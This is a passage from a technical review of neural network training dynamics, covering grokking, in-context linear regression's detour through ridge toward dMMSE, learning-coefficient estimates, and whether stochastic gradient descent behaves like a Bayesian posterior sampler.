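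Measures unrelated to the LLC can also rise and then fall during training. *Less is More* (2025) estimated the local dimension of a network's internal representations of its training data, which is the number of independent directions in which nearby representations vary. In the runs that grokked, this dimension rose for the first few thousand steps and then fell. In two runs with only 10% and 15% of the data, which did not generalize in the time allowed, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. The comparison with these two runs makes the result more informative than a curve from successful runs alone.

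In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply singular learning theory to a simplified model they built, which learns modular addition in terms of frequencies. They use half the number of active weights as a stand-in for the learning coefficient. This gives p²/2 for memorizing and p/2 for generalizing, or about 4,700 and 49 for p = 97. They state that these values are not measurements of the transformers they trained, and that an explicit penalty on active weights produces the sharp switch from memorizing to generalizing in their model.

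Their free energy argument also has the direction wrong. They assume that the general solution has a small excess loss and claim that the posterior moves towards it as n grows. But if the excess loss is fixed, more data favours the memorizing solution, because the loss term grows faster than the complexity term. The argument would work only if the excess loss shrank fast enough as n grew.

Two other studies question whether memorizing and generalizing networks occupy separate regions. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined ReLU networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that the networks could not generalize. Their weights still had most of the wave-like structure of the Fourier solution, and the angles of the input and output weights were related as addition requires. Idealized networks built from those angles reached 95.8% accuracy, while the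 original networks reached only 0.40%. According to the study, grokking sharpens a method that the network already contains.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also found gradual change. They trained 20 networks on addition mod 31 with update steps of fixed length, so the weights kept moving even when the gradient was small. During a period chosen in advance, held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%, while the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks' answers on every training pair stayed correct. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only the training pairs, reached 90% held-out accuracy over 3,000 steps earlier than the network itself, so the features were good enough to generalize before the original output layer was.

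These results are consistent with the LLC measurements, since complexity can fall gradually along a connected set of low-loss solutions. But they fit poorly with the idea that SGD stays in one basin and then jumps to another. They also make it harder to say which two LLCs to compare when applying the theory, because a network midway through the transition contains parts of both solutions. Nobody measured the LLC in either study. Measuring it would show whether it starts to fall when the features improve or only when the accuracy does.

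### How much data the general solution needs

Varying the amount of training data tests the LLC ranking more directly than the shape of a curve does. In the hackathon estimates, the memorizing solution had an LLC of about one per training pair, while the Fourier solution had an LLC of about 8p regardless of the number of pairs. If both rules hold for other training fractions, which nobody has checked, the memorizing solution is simpler below about 8p pairs and the Fourier solution is simpler above that. For p = 97, the two LLCs would be equal at about 776 pairs, or 8% of the table.

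The amount of data also matters in experiments. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking in networks trained on 20% of the table for p = 97, which is above this crossing, and generalization without the delay in networks trained on larger fractions. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer of about 12,000 parameters from many random seeds and measured how often it grokked. Grokking required the training data to cover enough of the table, and this threshold depended more on the modulus than on the task's structure.

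Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, with p between 113 and 613, support a data requirement that grows roughly as p^(5/3), faster than the simple prediction of 8p. If we set the constant in their rule to one for illustration, the requirement is about 2,600 pairs at p = 113 and 44,000 at p = 613, while 8p gives 904 and 4,904. Between these two thresholds, the Fourier solution should already have the lower LLC, yet the networks do not reliably find it. Either the hackathon's rules do not apply to these larger networks, or a lower LLC is not enough for training to reach a solution. Measuring the LLCs of both solutions near the observed threshold would help decide between these explanations. Networks trained on in-context regression can move in the opposite direction, from the general solution to a specialized one.

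## In-context linear regression, 2023 to 2025: a general solution that appears and then fades

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can often learn a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they study it in small transformers trained on linear regression, where they can calculate the best possible answers. With a moderate number of training tasks, these networks first learn a general method that works on any regression task, then replace it with a specialized method that works only on the tasks in their training data. This order is the reverse of grokking. The specialized method has the lower training loss, so this case involves the trade-off between loss and complexity that the free energy formula describes.

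### Two ways to solve the task

A task is a list t of eight numbers. Each training sequence uses one task and contains 16 examples. An example has an input x, which is a list of eight random numbers, and an output

y = t·x + noise

where t·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the noise has a variance of 0.125. The network reads the examples in order and predicts each y from its x and all the earlier examples. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over the 16 predictions.

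Before training, the experimenters draw M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, where M is called the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks. The inputs and noise are new for each sequence, so the network never sees the same sequence twice, but if M is small it sees each task very often.

There are two natural ways to estimate t from the examples. One is dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error, which assumes that t is one of the M training tasks. It weights each training task by how well that task explains the examples so far, and takes the weighted average:

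estimate of t = Σ pₘ·tₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp( −(squared errors of task m, added up) / 2σ² )

where σ² is the noise variance. The other is ridge regression, or ridge for short, which ignores the training tasks. It looks for the t that best fits the examples, with a slight pull towards zero:

estimate of t = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, Y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. In both cases, the prediction is the estimate of t multiplied by the new x.

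For example, suppose each task is a single number and the training tasks are +1 and −1. The first example has x = 1 and y = 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 for the task +1 and 2.25 for the task −1, so their weights are in the ratio e^(−1) to e^(−9), or about 3,000 to 1. The dMMSE estimate is therefore 0.999, while the ridge estimate is 0.5/1.125 = 0.444. The dMMSE estimate is much closer if the task is +1 and noise lowered the output, but ridge is closer if the task is a new one, +0.5. For the new task, further examples improve only the ridge estimate. After ten examples like the first, ridge gives 0.494 and dMMSE gives 1.

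For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss, while ridge has the lowest possible loss on new tasks. As M grows, the training tasks cover the task space more densely and the two methods' predictions converge. On training tasks, the predictions differ most early in a sequence, when the examples do not yet determine t.

Both methods are Bayesian. Ridge starts from a Gaussian prior over tasks, and dMMSE from a prior that gives equal weight to each of the M training tasks. These priors are over the task behind a single prompt, whereas the posterior in singular learning theory is over the network's parameters, so it gives weight to ridge and dMMSE as competing solutions.

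### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on up to 2²⁰ tasks, with a noise variance of 0.25. At the end of training, networks trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched dMMSE. Those trained on more tasks were closer to ridge. They did much better than dMMSE on new tasks but had a higher training loss.

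The researchers next gave the networks more sequences per task, by using larger batches or more training steps. More data from the same tasks should favour dMMSE, and it did when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). Above that threshold, more data moved the networks closer to ridge. In a smaller, four-layer network, this task-diversity threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Weight decay lowered the threshold.

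Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks above the threshold only needed more training. They trained the smaller network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold stayed where it was. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the networks approached ridge and then moved away again. The step at which they came closest grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the networks kept approaching ridge until training ended, which was after the step at which this rule predicts they would come closest.

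Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, described in more detail how networks approach ridge and then move away from it, which they called forgetting. It occurred in networks trained on between 2⁷ and 2¹¹ tasks. The loss on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge, then rose, and ended training between the values for ridge and dMMSE. They suggested that a bias towards simple solutions might be responsible, which could explain why ridge appears first but not why it fades.

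### Stages in which the learning coefficient falls

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout training for a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. They drew a new task for every sequence, so the network had no fixed set of tasks to specialize in, and ridge was the best possible solution. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in the network within each stage.

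| Training steps | Estimated LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | Rises | The network learns to predict about zero, the best guess without examples |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises | It learns to use the examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | Falls | It improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | Falls | The same trend continues |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage, after step 320,000. Runs from other random seeds had similar stages.

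In the first two stages, the loss falls and the LLC rises, as in the superposition runs. In the next two, both fall, so there is no trade-off between them and the leading terms of the free energy predict no Bayesian transition there. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of network development do not account for these stages. They note that lowering the LLC at constant loss also lowers the free energy. This would explain why the posterior favours the later network, but not why training takes so long to reach it, a problem that also arises in grokking.

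During the third and fourth stages, a large fraction of the weights in the transformer's last layer normalization module went to zero, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. The module multiplies each dimension of the network's internal signal by one of these trainable weights. The conjecture is plausible because a zero weight blocks whatever the earlier layers put in that dimension from reaching the output through the module, so many parameters can vary with little effect on the loss.

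While the LLC estimate fell, the network got worse on inputs much larger than those it usually saw in training, so a lower LLC did not mean broader generalization here. Hessian-based measures did not show clear stage boundaries in this network, whereas in Cullen and colleagues' grokking runs the trace of the Hessian followed the LLC closely until after the networks had generalized.

### A detour through ridge

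Carroll and colleagues studied the fading of ridge directly in 2025 and named it transient ridge. Their transformer had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They trained it 24 times for 150,000 steps each, with M ranging from 1 to 2¹⁵ and one run with unlimited tasks. Every run started from the same parameters and used no weight decay. Each larger task set contained all the smaller ones, so every network trained on the first task and the researchers could compare all the networks on it.

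To compare the runs, they took 512 sequences from this shared task and recorded each network's 16 predictions per sequence at about 2,200 points in training, which gave a list of 8,192 numbers for each checkpoint. They then applied principal component analysis to the lists from all the runs together to find the directions along which the lists varied most. The first component mostly followed progress in training. The second matched the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although neither method had been included in the analysis.

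With few tasks, the networks went straight to dMMSE. As M increased, their paths bent more towards ridge before turning back to dMMSE. Networks with up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, and networks with 362 or more ended close to ridge. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two methods, and their loss was still falling slowly.

The plots need some caution because the two components account for only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues therefore rely on a second measurement, the loss on new tasks, which fell and then rose for M between 16 and 128. The table gives the step at which this loss was lowest.

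| Training tasks M | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | The finished network resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Neither closely |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

The turning point generally comes later with more tasks. Step counts probably understate how much later, because the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps. Going from 32 to 128 tasks moves the turning point from step 3,180 to step 14,700, a factor of 4.6, but increases the sum of the learning rates up to that point by a factor of about 21. Any theory that substitutes training time for the number of data points has to specify which measure of time it uses.

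### The explanation by loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the log-odds formula, in which a loss gap multiplied by n competes with an LLC gap multiplied by log n. They distinguish three cases:

- With few tasks, dMMSE has a much lower loss than ridge and also a lower LLC, because it has little to store. The formula favours dMMSE at every n, so training should go straight there.
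- With an intermediate number of tasks, dMMSE still has the lower loss but now has the higher LLC. The formula favours ridge at first and dMMSE later, so training should approach ridge and then leave it.
- With many tasks, dMMSE has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC. The formula favours dMMSE only at very large n, so training should reach ridge and stay there for as long as anyone is likely to run it.

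As M increases, the loss gap shrinks and the LLC gap grows, and both changes delay the switch. In the earlier numerical example, halving the loss gap and doubling the LLC gap would move the switch from about 4,170 to about 19,800 data points.

To test this explanation, Carroll and colleagues estimated both gaps. They calculated the losses of ridge and dMMSE from their formulas. The loss gap shrank as M grew, and the trained networks had losses close to those of the methods they resembled. The shrinking gap is weak evidence for the theory because it follows from the definitions of the two methods.

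The LLC estimates are a better test because they could have contradicted the explanation. The LLC depends on the architecture, so an idealized method doesn't have one, and Carroll and colleagues measured fully trained networks instead. Networks trained on many tasks all had about the same LLC as the network trained on unlimited tasks, so Carroll and colleagues used that value for ridge. They used networks trained on few tasks to represent dMMSE. The LLC of these networks started below the ridge value, increased with M, and crossed the ridge value at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared, as the explanation requires.

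The paper also reports on three smaller architectures, which behaved in much the same way. Their thresholds were slightly lower.

### Gaps in the explanation

The estimated LLC of dMMSE stopped increasing above 32 tasks, although it should keep growing if the explanation is right. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only partly implement dMMSE beyond that number. If the estimates are accurate, only the shrinking loss gap can explain why the turning point moves from step 3,180 at 32 tasks to step 29,700 at 256.

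The estimates are uncertain, especially for dMMSE. The sampler had not settled by the end of its runs for the networks trained on the fewest tasks, which represent dMMSE. If their loss was still drifting upward, their estimated LLCs are too low, and the true crossing is at a smaller M than the measured one. The sampler also moved quite far from the trained networks. Carroll and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimated LLC of 10, for example, would mean that the loss during the run averaged 0.33 above the loss at the trained parameters, which is more than twice the noise variance. At this distance, the estimate may describe a wide region around the network better than it describes the solution itself.

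Carroll and colleagues also took their LLC for ridge too late in training, from networks at step 150,000. A network with 64 tasks starts to leave ridge at about step 9,200. Between those steps, the LLC of the unlimited-task network changes, falling late in training as in Hoogland and colleagues' experiment. The ridge-like network that dMMSE replaces at step 9,200 may therefore have a quite different LLC from the value they used.

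Carroll and colleagues partly address this in an appendix that tracks the LLC through training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC spikes at about the time the network starts to move away from ridge, which is consistent with a move from a simpler solution to a more complex one. For larger intermediate values, the spike is weaker or missing. They suggest that the LLC's general decline late in training may hide it. These estimates come from networks in the middle of a transition, when the estimator is least reliable.

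Their use of the formula assumes that the lower-order terms cancel. These terms moved the predicted switch by about a third in the superposition model, and nobody has calculated them for a transformer. The formula also requires each solution to be a minimum within its own region. If a network reaches ridge and leaves within a few thousand steps, the loss may slope downhill from ridge all the way to dMMSE. In that case, ridge is a slow stretch of the training path and has no LLC in the strict sense.

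The results disagree most clearly with the theory above the threshold. For every finite M, dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge, so the formula implies that networks should eventually adopt it, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons and do not settle on one.

The network may be too small to implement dMMSE for so many tasks, which would be consistent with the lower thresholds of the smaller architectures. But storing 362 tasks takes only 2,896 numbers, about 0.1% of the network's parameter count, so if the network is too small, it must lack the capacity to use the stored tasks.

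The networks may also have needed more training. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because in networks near the threshold the loss on new tasks reached its minimum well before the end of training, for example at step 28,300 with 362 tasks. But the loss would also have reached its minimum early if the networks had then begun to move very slowly away from ridge. The results of Raventós and colleagues, who defined their threshold differently, also make insufficient training a more likely explanation than it first seems. In their eight-layer network, more data still moved the network away from ridge at up to 2¹⁴ tasks, although the finished networks had stopped matching dMMSE at about 64 tasks. A network that resembles ridge at the end of training may therefore still be moving towards dMMSE.

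Third, the networks may lose the ability to change. The threshold is roughly the point where the turn towards dMMSE would overlap with the general fall in the LLC. If this fall reflects the same collapse of internal weights that Hoogland and colleagues saw, the collapse could make a later move to dMMSE difficult. Finally, gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule here.

### A Bayesian model with a different measure of complexity

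Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also explain the detour by a trade-off between loss and complexity, but without singular learning theory. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of a general and a specialized method's predictions, which are ridge and dMMSE in the case of regression. The weights come from a Bayesian comparison in which the log-odds for the specialized method are

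γ·N^(1−α)·Δloss − Δcomplexity

N is the number of training steps, and Δloss is the general method's loss on the training tasks minus the specialized method's. To measure a method's complexity, they write out its code and the data it needs, compress both with several standard programs, and take the smallest size. They then raise this size to a power β. Δcomplexity is the difference between the two methods' resulting values, multiplied by log 2.

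The exponent 1 − α makes evidence accumulate more slowly than training steps. It is based on the observation that a network's loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training. The complexity term stays constant during training, whereas the corresponding term in the free energy formula grows as log n.

Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they made numerical predictions. They fitted α, β and γ to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the behaviour of networks under other conditions as well. In regression, the predictions explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on average. The model also did well on two other tasks, estimating the mix of balls in an urn and classification.

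Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of steps at which a network should be halfway between the two methods:

N* = (Δcomplexity / (γ·Δloss))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 1/2, for example, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss would quadruple the number of steps. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that this time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and they measured such growth in the urn task, although the last two points deviated from the prediction. Raventós and colleagues found slower growth, as M^0.47, in their regression experiments, but they recorded when a network was closest to ridge, which happens well before it is halfway to dMMSE.

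The model also explains the threshold differently. When the two methods make nearly the same predictions, Δloss is close to zero and N* can exceed the length of any practical training run. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on very many tasks still moved slowly towards the specialized method. They contrast this with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that more training only brings such networks closer to the general method.

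The close fit supports the trade-off, but it is weaker evidence that compressed size is the right measure of complexity. Random tasks barely compress, so the size of the specialized method should grow roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. The fitted power β adjusts how fast the penalty grows, so any other measure that increases as a power of the number of tasks could probably fit about as well. In wider networks, the fitted β was smaller and the networks specialized more. Compressed size does not depend on the network, so β has to account for this effect, whereas the LLC depends on the architecture by definition. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that architecture-dependent measures could improve their model. A useful next test would be to replace compressed sizes with measured LLCs in the same formula.

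### Explanations by learning speed and competition

Other researchers explain the same pattern by how quickly a network can learn each method. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a classification task in which each of K random items has one of two labels. A training sequence shows 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can copy the label from the prompt, which also works for new items, or recall it from its weights, which works only for the K training items.

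In their model, one part of the network copies, another part memorizes, and the network adds the two outputs. The parts compete because they learn from the same errors. Once memorizing has removed most of the error, little signal remains for learning to copy, and vice versa. The network learns to copy only if it can do so before it has memorized the training items.

The measured time to memorize K items grows as about K^0.7, while the time to learn copying grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. The number of items above which the network learns to copy rather than memorize should therefore grow as the prompt length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Nguyen and Reddy then measured an exponent of 1.41 in their transformer. At about 10,000 items, close to the threshold, the transformer learned to copy fairly early with some random seeds and never with others, and few runs fell in between.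 In separate tests, the memorizing part could store every data set they tried, up to 50,000 items, so lack of capacity was not the cause.

Learning speed could also explain why regression networks with few tasks go straight to dMMSE, since they could learn a handful of tasks before they discover ridge. On the LLC account, they do so because dMMSE is simpler than ridge when there are few tasks. Storing more tasks takes longer and requires more complexity, so both accounts predict the same outcome, and the order in which the methods appear cannot show which is right.

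The two settings differ more in how the general method fades. Copying and memorizing can both answer every training question correctly, so neither has a lasting advantage in loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, copying faded only when they applied stronger weight decay to the copying part than to the memorizing one. Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, and ridge faded anyway. Their networks could reduce their training loss by moving from ridge to dMMSE, which is enough to explain why they eventually did.

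Singh and colleagues question whether the methods are separate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), they trained transformers on a task that a network could solve from the prompt or from its weights. In-context learning appeared and then gave way to a method that combined the two approaches. The temporary and final methods shared some internal circuits, so they helped each other develop as well as competing, a mixture the paper calls "coopetition". Nguyen and Reddy's model treats the copying and memorizing parts as largely independent, which would not hold for these networks. Shared circuits also complicate the Bayesian account, because its formula compares two separate regions and does not describe whether building one solution makes the other easier to reach.

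An experiment can distinguish learning speed from a Bayesian preference only if it changes one without the other. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this for a related task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general method counts which states have followed the current one in the prompt. The specialized method works out which of the K chains produced the prompt and uses that chain's stored probabilities. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks never learned the general method. Above that, they learned it and later lost it, unless the number of chains was very large.

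In one experiment, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in part of the circuit for the general method by scaling its gradient, and the threshold of 94 roughly doubled. Scaling the gradient changes how training moves through parameter space but not the function that each parameter setting computes, so the loss and LLC of each solution stay the same, as does the posterior. A theory based only on those quantities cannot explain the shift. In a second experiment, they gave the network the identity of the chain, which made memorizing faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. This result is less decisive because the extra information probably also makes the specialized solution simpler.

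These experiments concern whether the general method appears at all. The time until it fades followed a different pattern, increasing steeply as K approached about 7,000. The rule Gibson and colleagues fitted implies that the general method would last about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500, and would never fade above 7,000. They attribute this second threshold to the network's inability to store and retrieve so many chains reliably. If regression transformers have a similar limit, ridge could last indefinitely above it. This would not contradict the free energy formula, because no setting of the network's parameters would implement dMMSE well enough to achieve a lower loss than ridge.

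## Can free energy predict when, or whether, gradient descent moves?

Some networks stay in a solution that the free energy formula disfavours. Superposition networks never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, and regression networks trained on many tasks never left the ridge solution. The formula describes a posterior, so it can predict where training ends only if SGD roughly samples from that posterior. Even then, it gives the share of networks in each solution, but not how long they take to reach it.

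### When SGD would sample from the posterior

SGD would follow the posterior if its noise, like thermal noise, were equally strong in every direction and at every point, and if training lasted long enough for the network to cross the barriers between solutions many times in both directions. The starting point would then stop mattering, and the share of time spent in each region would match that region's posterior weight.

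*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes this ideal case. If the noise were uniform, SGD would follow the Langevin equation, which combines movement down the gradient with Gaussian noise. The temperature would be proportional to the strength of the noise. At temperature 1, the chance of finding the network at a given minimum is proportional to the posterior weight around it.

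Experimenters can approximate this case by computing the gradient on all the data and adding artificial noise. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks this way in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*. Their approximate theory of the posterior predicted that the networks would not learn the target pattern below a critical number of training examples, and would abruptly start to learn it above that number. The trained networks made this change at roughly the predicted number, but then improved much faster than the basic theory predicted.

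The prediction also depends on using the right temperature, because n data points at temperature T count as n/T. A superposition network trained on 1,000 examples at temperature 2 would behave as if it had 500, and at 500 the formula still ranks the 5-gon above the 6-gon. But temperature alone cannot explain those runs, because some of them moved to the 5⁺-gon, which the formula does not rank first at any sample size.

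### The argument for ordinary SGD

Ordinary SGD gets its noise from the random choice of batches. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what this noise does near a minimum when the learning rate is constant. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upward in every direction. SGD then settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. For one parameter, the two variances are

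SGD: εc / (2Sa)  posterior: 1 / (na)

where ε is the learning rate, S the batch size, a the curvature of the loss and c the variance of the gradient between single examples. They are equal when ε = 2S/(nc). With 1,000 data points, batches of 20 and c = 4, the matching learning rate is 0.01.

With many parameters, a single learning rate usually cannot match the posterior in every direction. The best single rate uses the average of c over all directions. If noise and curvature have the same axes, a direction with a tenth of the average noise then gets a tenth of the spread it would have under the posterior. Mandt and colleagues proved that multiplying each step by the inverse of the noise covariance, suitably scaled, would give the exact posterior, but ordinary SGD does not do this. In linear and logistic regression, they brought SGD's distribution close to the posterior.

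Neural networks break the fourth assumption. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out in *Almost Bayesian* that minima in neural networks are generally degenerate, so a theory of quadratic minima cannot describe them accurately. The 5-gon, for example, has flat directions along which the posterior spreads out but SGD does not move.

The result also applies only near a single minimum. Mandt and colleagues distinguish an early search phase, of which they say "it is hard to say anything general", from a late phase in which SGD hovers around one minimum. They add that leaving a minimum typically takes time exponential in the height of the barrier. Whether a network ends up memorizing or generalizing, or implementing ridge or dMMSE, involves moves between regions, which the theory does not cover. Cullen and colleagues cite this work as a reason that Bayesian rankings of solutions remain relevant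 to grokking, but it supports a Bayesian description of the fluctuations around one solution much better than a ranking of several.

### "Almost" a Bayesian sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with the posterior across many training runs, without assuming anything about the shape of the minima. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training up to a million times from random starting weights and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. They treated networks that gave the same 100 labels as having learned the same function.

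For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes a Bayesian network in the limit of infinite width. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labelings, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability in both the SGD runs and the posterior samples. For each of these labelings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The labelings that appeared in both sets covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The SGD networks made slightly more test errors on average than the posterior samples, 1.88% against 1.61%.

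The "almost" in the title refers to smaller differences that depend on the optimizer, batch size and learning rate. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture and starting distribution explain most of its preference for functions that generalize, and that SGD itself explains little of it.

This is good evidence that SGD can act like a posterior sampler, but it concerns a different kind of choice from those in the toy models. Every run had a new random start, so the experiment averages over starting points and doesn't test moves within a run. Most runs stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, when a network that later groks would still be memorizing. The infinitely wide network also has fixed features, like the lazy networks that cannot learn modular addition efficiently. A factor of ten matters little among 10³⁰ labelings, but it would move the switch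 between the 5-gon and the 6-gon by about 125 data points.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker extended the theory of late training to degenerate minima. They treat SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the shape of the pores and a second number, the spectral dimension, describes how much of the available space SGD reaches in a given time. The distance travelled after t steps grows as

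t^(spectral dimension / 2·LLC)

Ordinary diffusion has an exponent of 1/2. The fitted exponents were 0.33 for a small language model and 0.004 for ResNet18. If the fit for ResNet18 held indefinitely, a million times as many steps would take it only about 6% farther. Even if the posterior favoured a distant solution, a network that moves so slowly would be unlikely to find it.

They also derive a version of the posterior that SGD should follow within a region, with a temperature that depends on the LLC. The derivation requires large batches, a small learning rate, a roughly constant LLC in the region and a steady state "(if it exists)", in the words of the abstract of Hennick and De Baerdemacker's 2026 conference version. To test it, they trained many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and sorted the trained networks into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster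 more than the posterior did. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions almost coincided. But the correction contains an adjustable length scale, which they chose by comparing the theory with the observed SGD frequencies, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting.

### Two tests of transition times

None of this work says when a network should move from one solution to another. Lakkapragada tested a direct proposal, modelled on Svante Arrhenius's law for the speed of chemical reactions:

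transition time ∝ exp( β·ΔF )

where ΔF is the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, and β depends on training settings such as the learning rate. With a positive β, this formula predicts that larger drops in free energy take longer. Lakkapragada nevertheless counted the opposite pattern as agreement. A larger drop making the transition faster is the more natural idea, but the test would be stronger if the formula had the sign that the experiment was meant to confirm.

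The main test used addition mod 53. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the number pairs and saved measurements at 100 evenly spaced points in each run. For the 168 networks that grokked, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated ΔF, and plotted it against the logarithm of the time between memorizing and generalizing. In the linear fit, larger drops in free energy went with shorter times, but the fit was weak (a low R²).

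The 332 runs that did not grok are missing from the plot. Some of them might have grokked with more training, and their times would then have been the longest. Leaving them out can change the slope, or even create one. Standard statistical methods can include runs that have not grokked yet, and they would suit these data well.

Errors in the LLC also have a large effect on ΔF. With about 1,124 training pairs, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in the LLC difference changes ΔF by about 70. The networks all had the same architecture and task, and in the earlier hackathon the LLCs of generalizing networks at p = 53 differed by only about 10%. Much of the variation in ΔF may therefore be noise from the sampler, which would weaken the fit even if the proposed law were correct.

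The second test used 60 superposition networks, whose loss can drop several times in one run. Lakkapragada smoothed each loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease over the run. This time the slope was positive, but a simpler method without smoothing gave a negative slope. He called the result inconclusive, which is fair, since the sign of the slope depended on the detection method.

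### Why the barrier matters

The larger problem is that both tests used only the free energy at the two endpoints. In Arrhenius's law, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier that molecules must cross. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale because the barrier is too high.

The free energies of two solutions determine their long-run shares of networks, but the time needed to reach those shares also depends on the barrier between them. Suppose solution u lies 3 units below the top of the barrier, its rival v lies 8 units below it, and the temperature is 1. Networks cross from u to v at a rate proportional to e⁻³ and back at a rate proportional to e⁻⁸, so in the long run v holds e⁵, or about 150, times as many networks as u. If the barrier rises by 4 units, both rates fall by a factor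 of about 55. Their ratio stays the same, so the long-run shares don't change, but the networks take about 55 times as long to reach them.

The difference between endpoints could still predict times if larger drops usually came with lower barriers. Nobody has shown that they do in neural networks, and Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barriers as future work. Wang and Zhu's formula includes the barrier, but it applies only to an idealized case.

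A barrier law also predicts how much the waiting times should vary. If a network has the same small chance of crossing at every step, the waiting times of identical networks follow an exponential distribution. With an average of 10,000 steps, one run in ten would cross within about 1,050 steps and one in ten would need more than 23,000. The natural logarithm of the waiting time would have a standard deviation of 1.28. If the average waiting times of different networks varied by the same amount on the log scale, even a perfect predictor of those averages would reach an R² of only 0.5 on the log waiting times of individual runs.

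A weak fit therefore doesn't rule out a barrier law, but the spread of the times could rule one out. An experimenter could train many networks from the same memorizing checkpoint, changing only the order of the batches. Exponentially distributed times would suggest random escapes over a barrier. If the times clustered around a typical value, a steady drift would be more likely, such as weight decay shrinking the weights. The gradual changes that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found in grokking networks make a drift plausible.

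### Movement without a barrier

Noise can also move a network between solutions when there is no barrier at all. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, considers a network that already has zero training loss and follows it as noise moves it among the other parameters with zero loss. The process is

dX = −(1/η)·∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss on a fixed data set, η is the learning rate and B is random motion of equal strength in every direction. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η² training steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Larsson studies the limit in which the learning rate goes to zero and the process can no longer leave the zero-loss set.

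The loss w₁⁴w₂², for example, is zero on both axes. The LLC is 1/2 along the first axis, where w₂ = 0, and 1/4 along the second, where w₁ = 0. A network on the first axis sits in a valley whose width is proportional to 1/w₁², so it widens towards the origin. Random motion tends to carry the network into the wider part, which has the same effect as a pull of strength 2/w₁ towards the origin. When the network reaches the origin, it moves onto the second axis and never returns to the first. By this approximation, a network that starts at w₁ = 1 reaches the origin in half a unit of time on average, or 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

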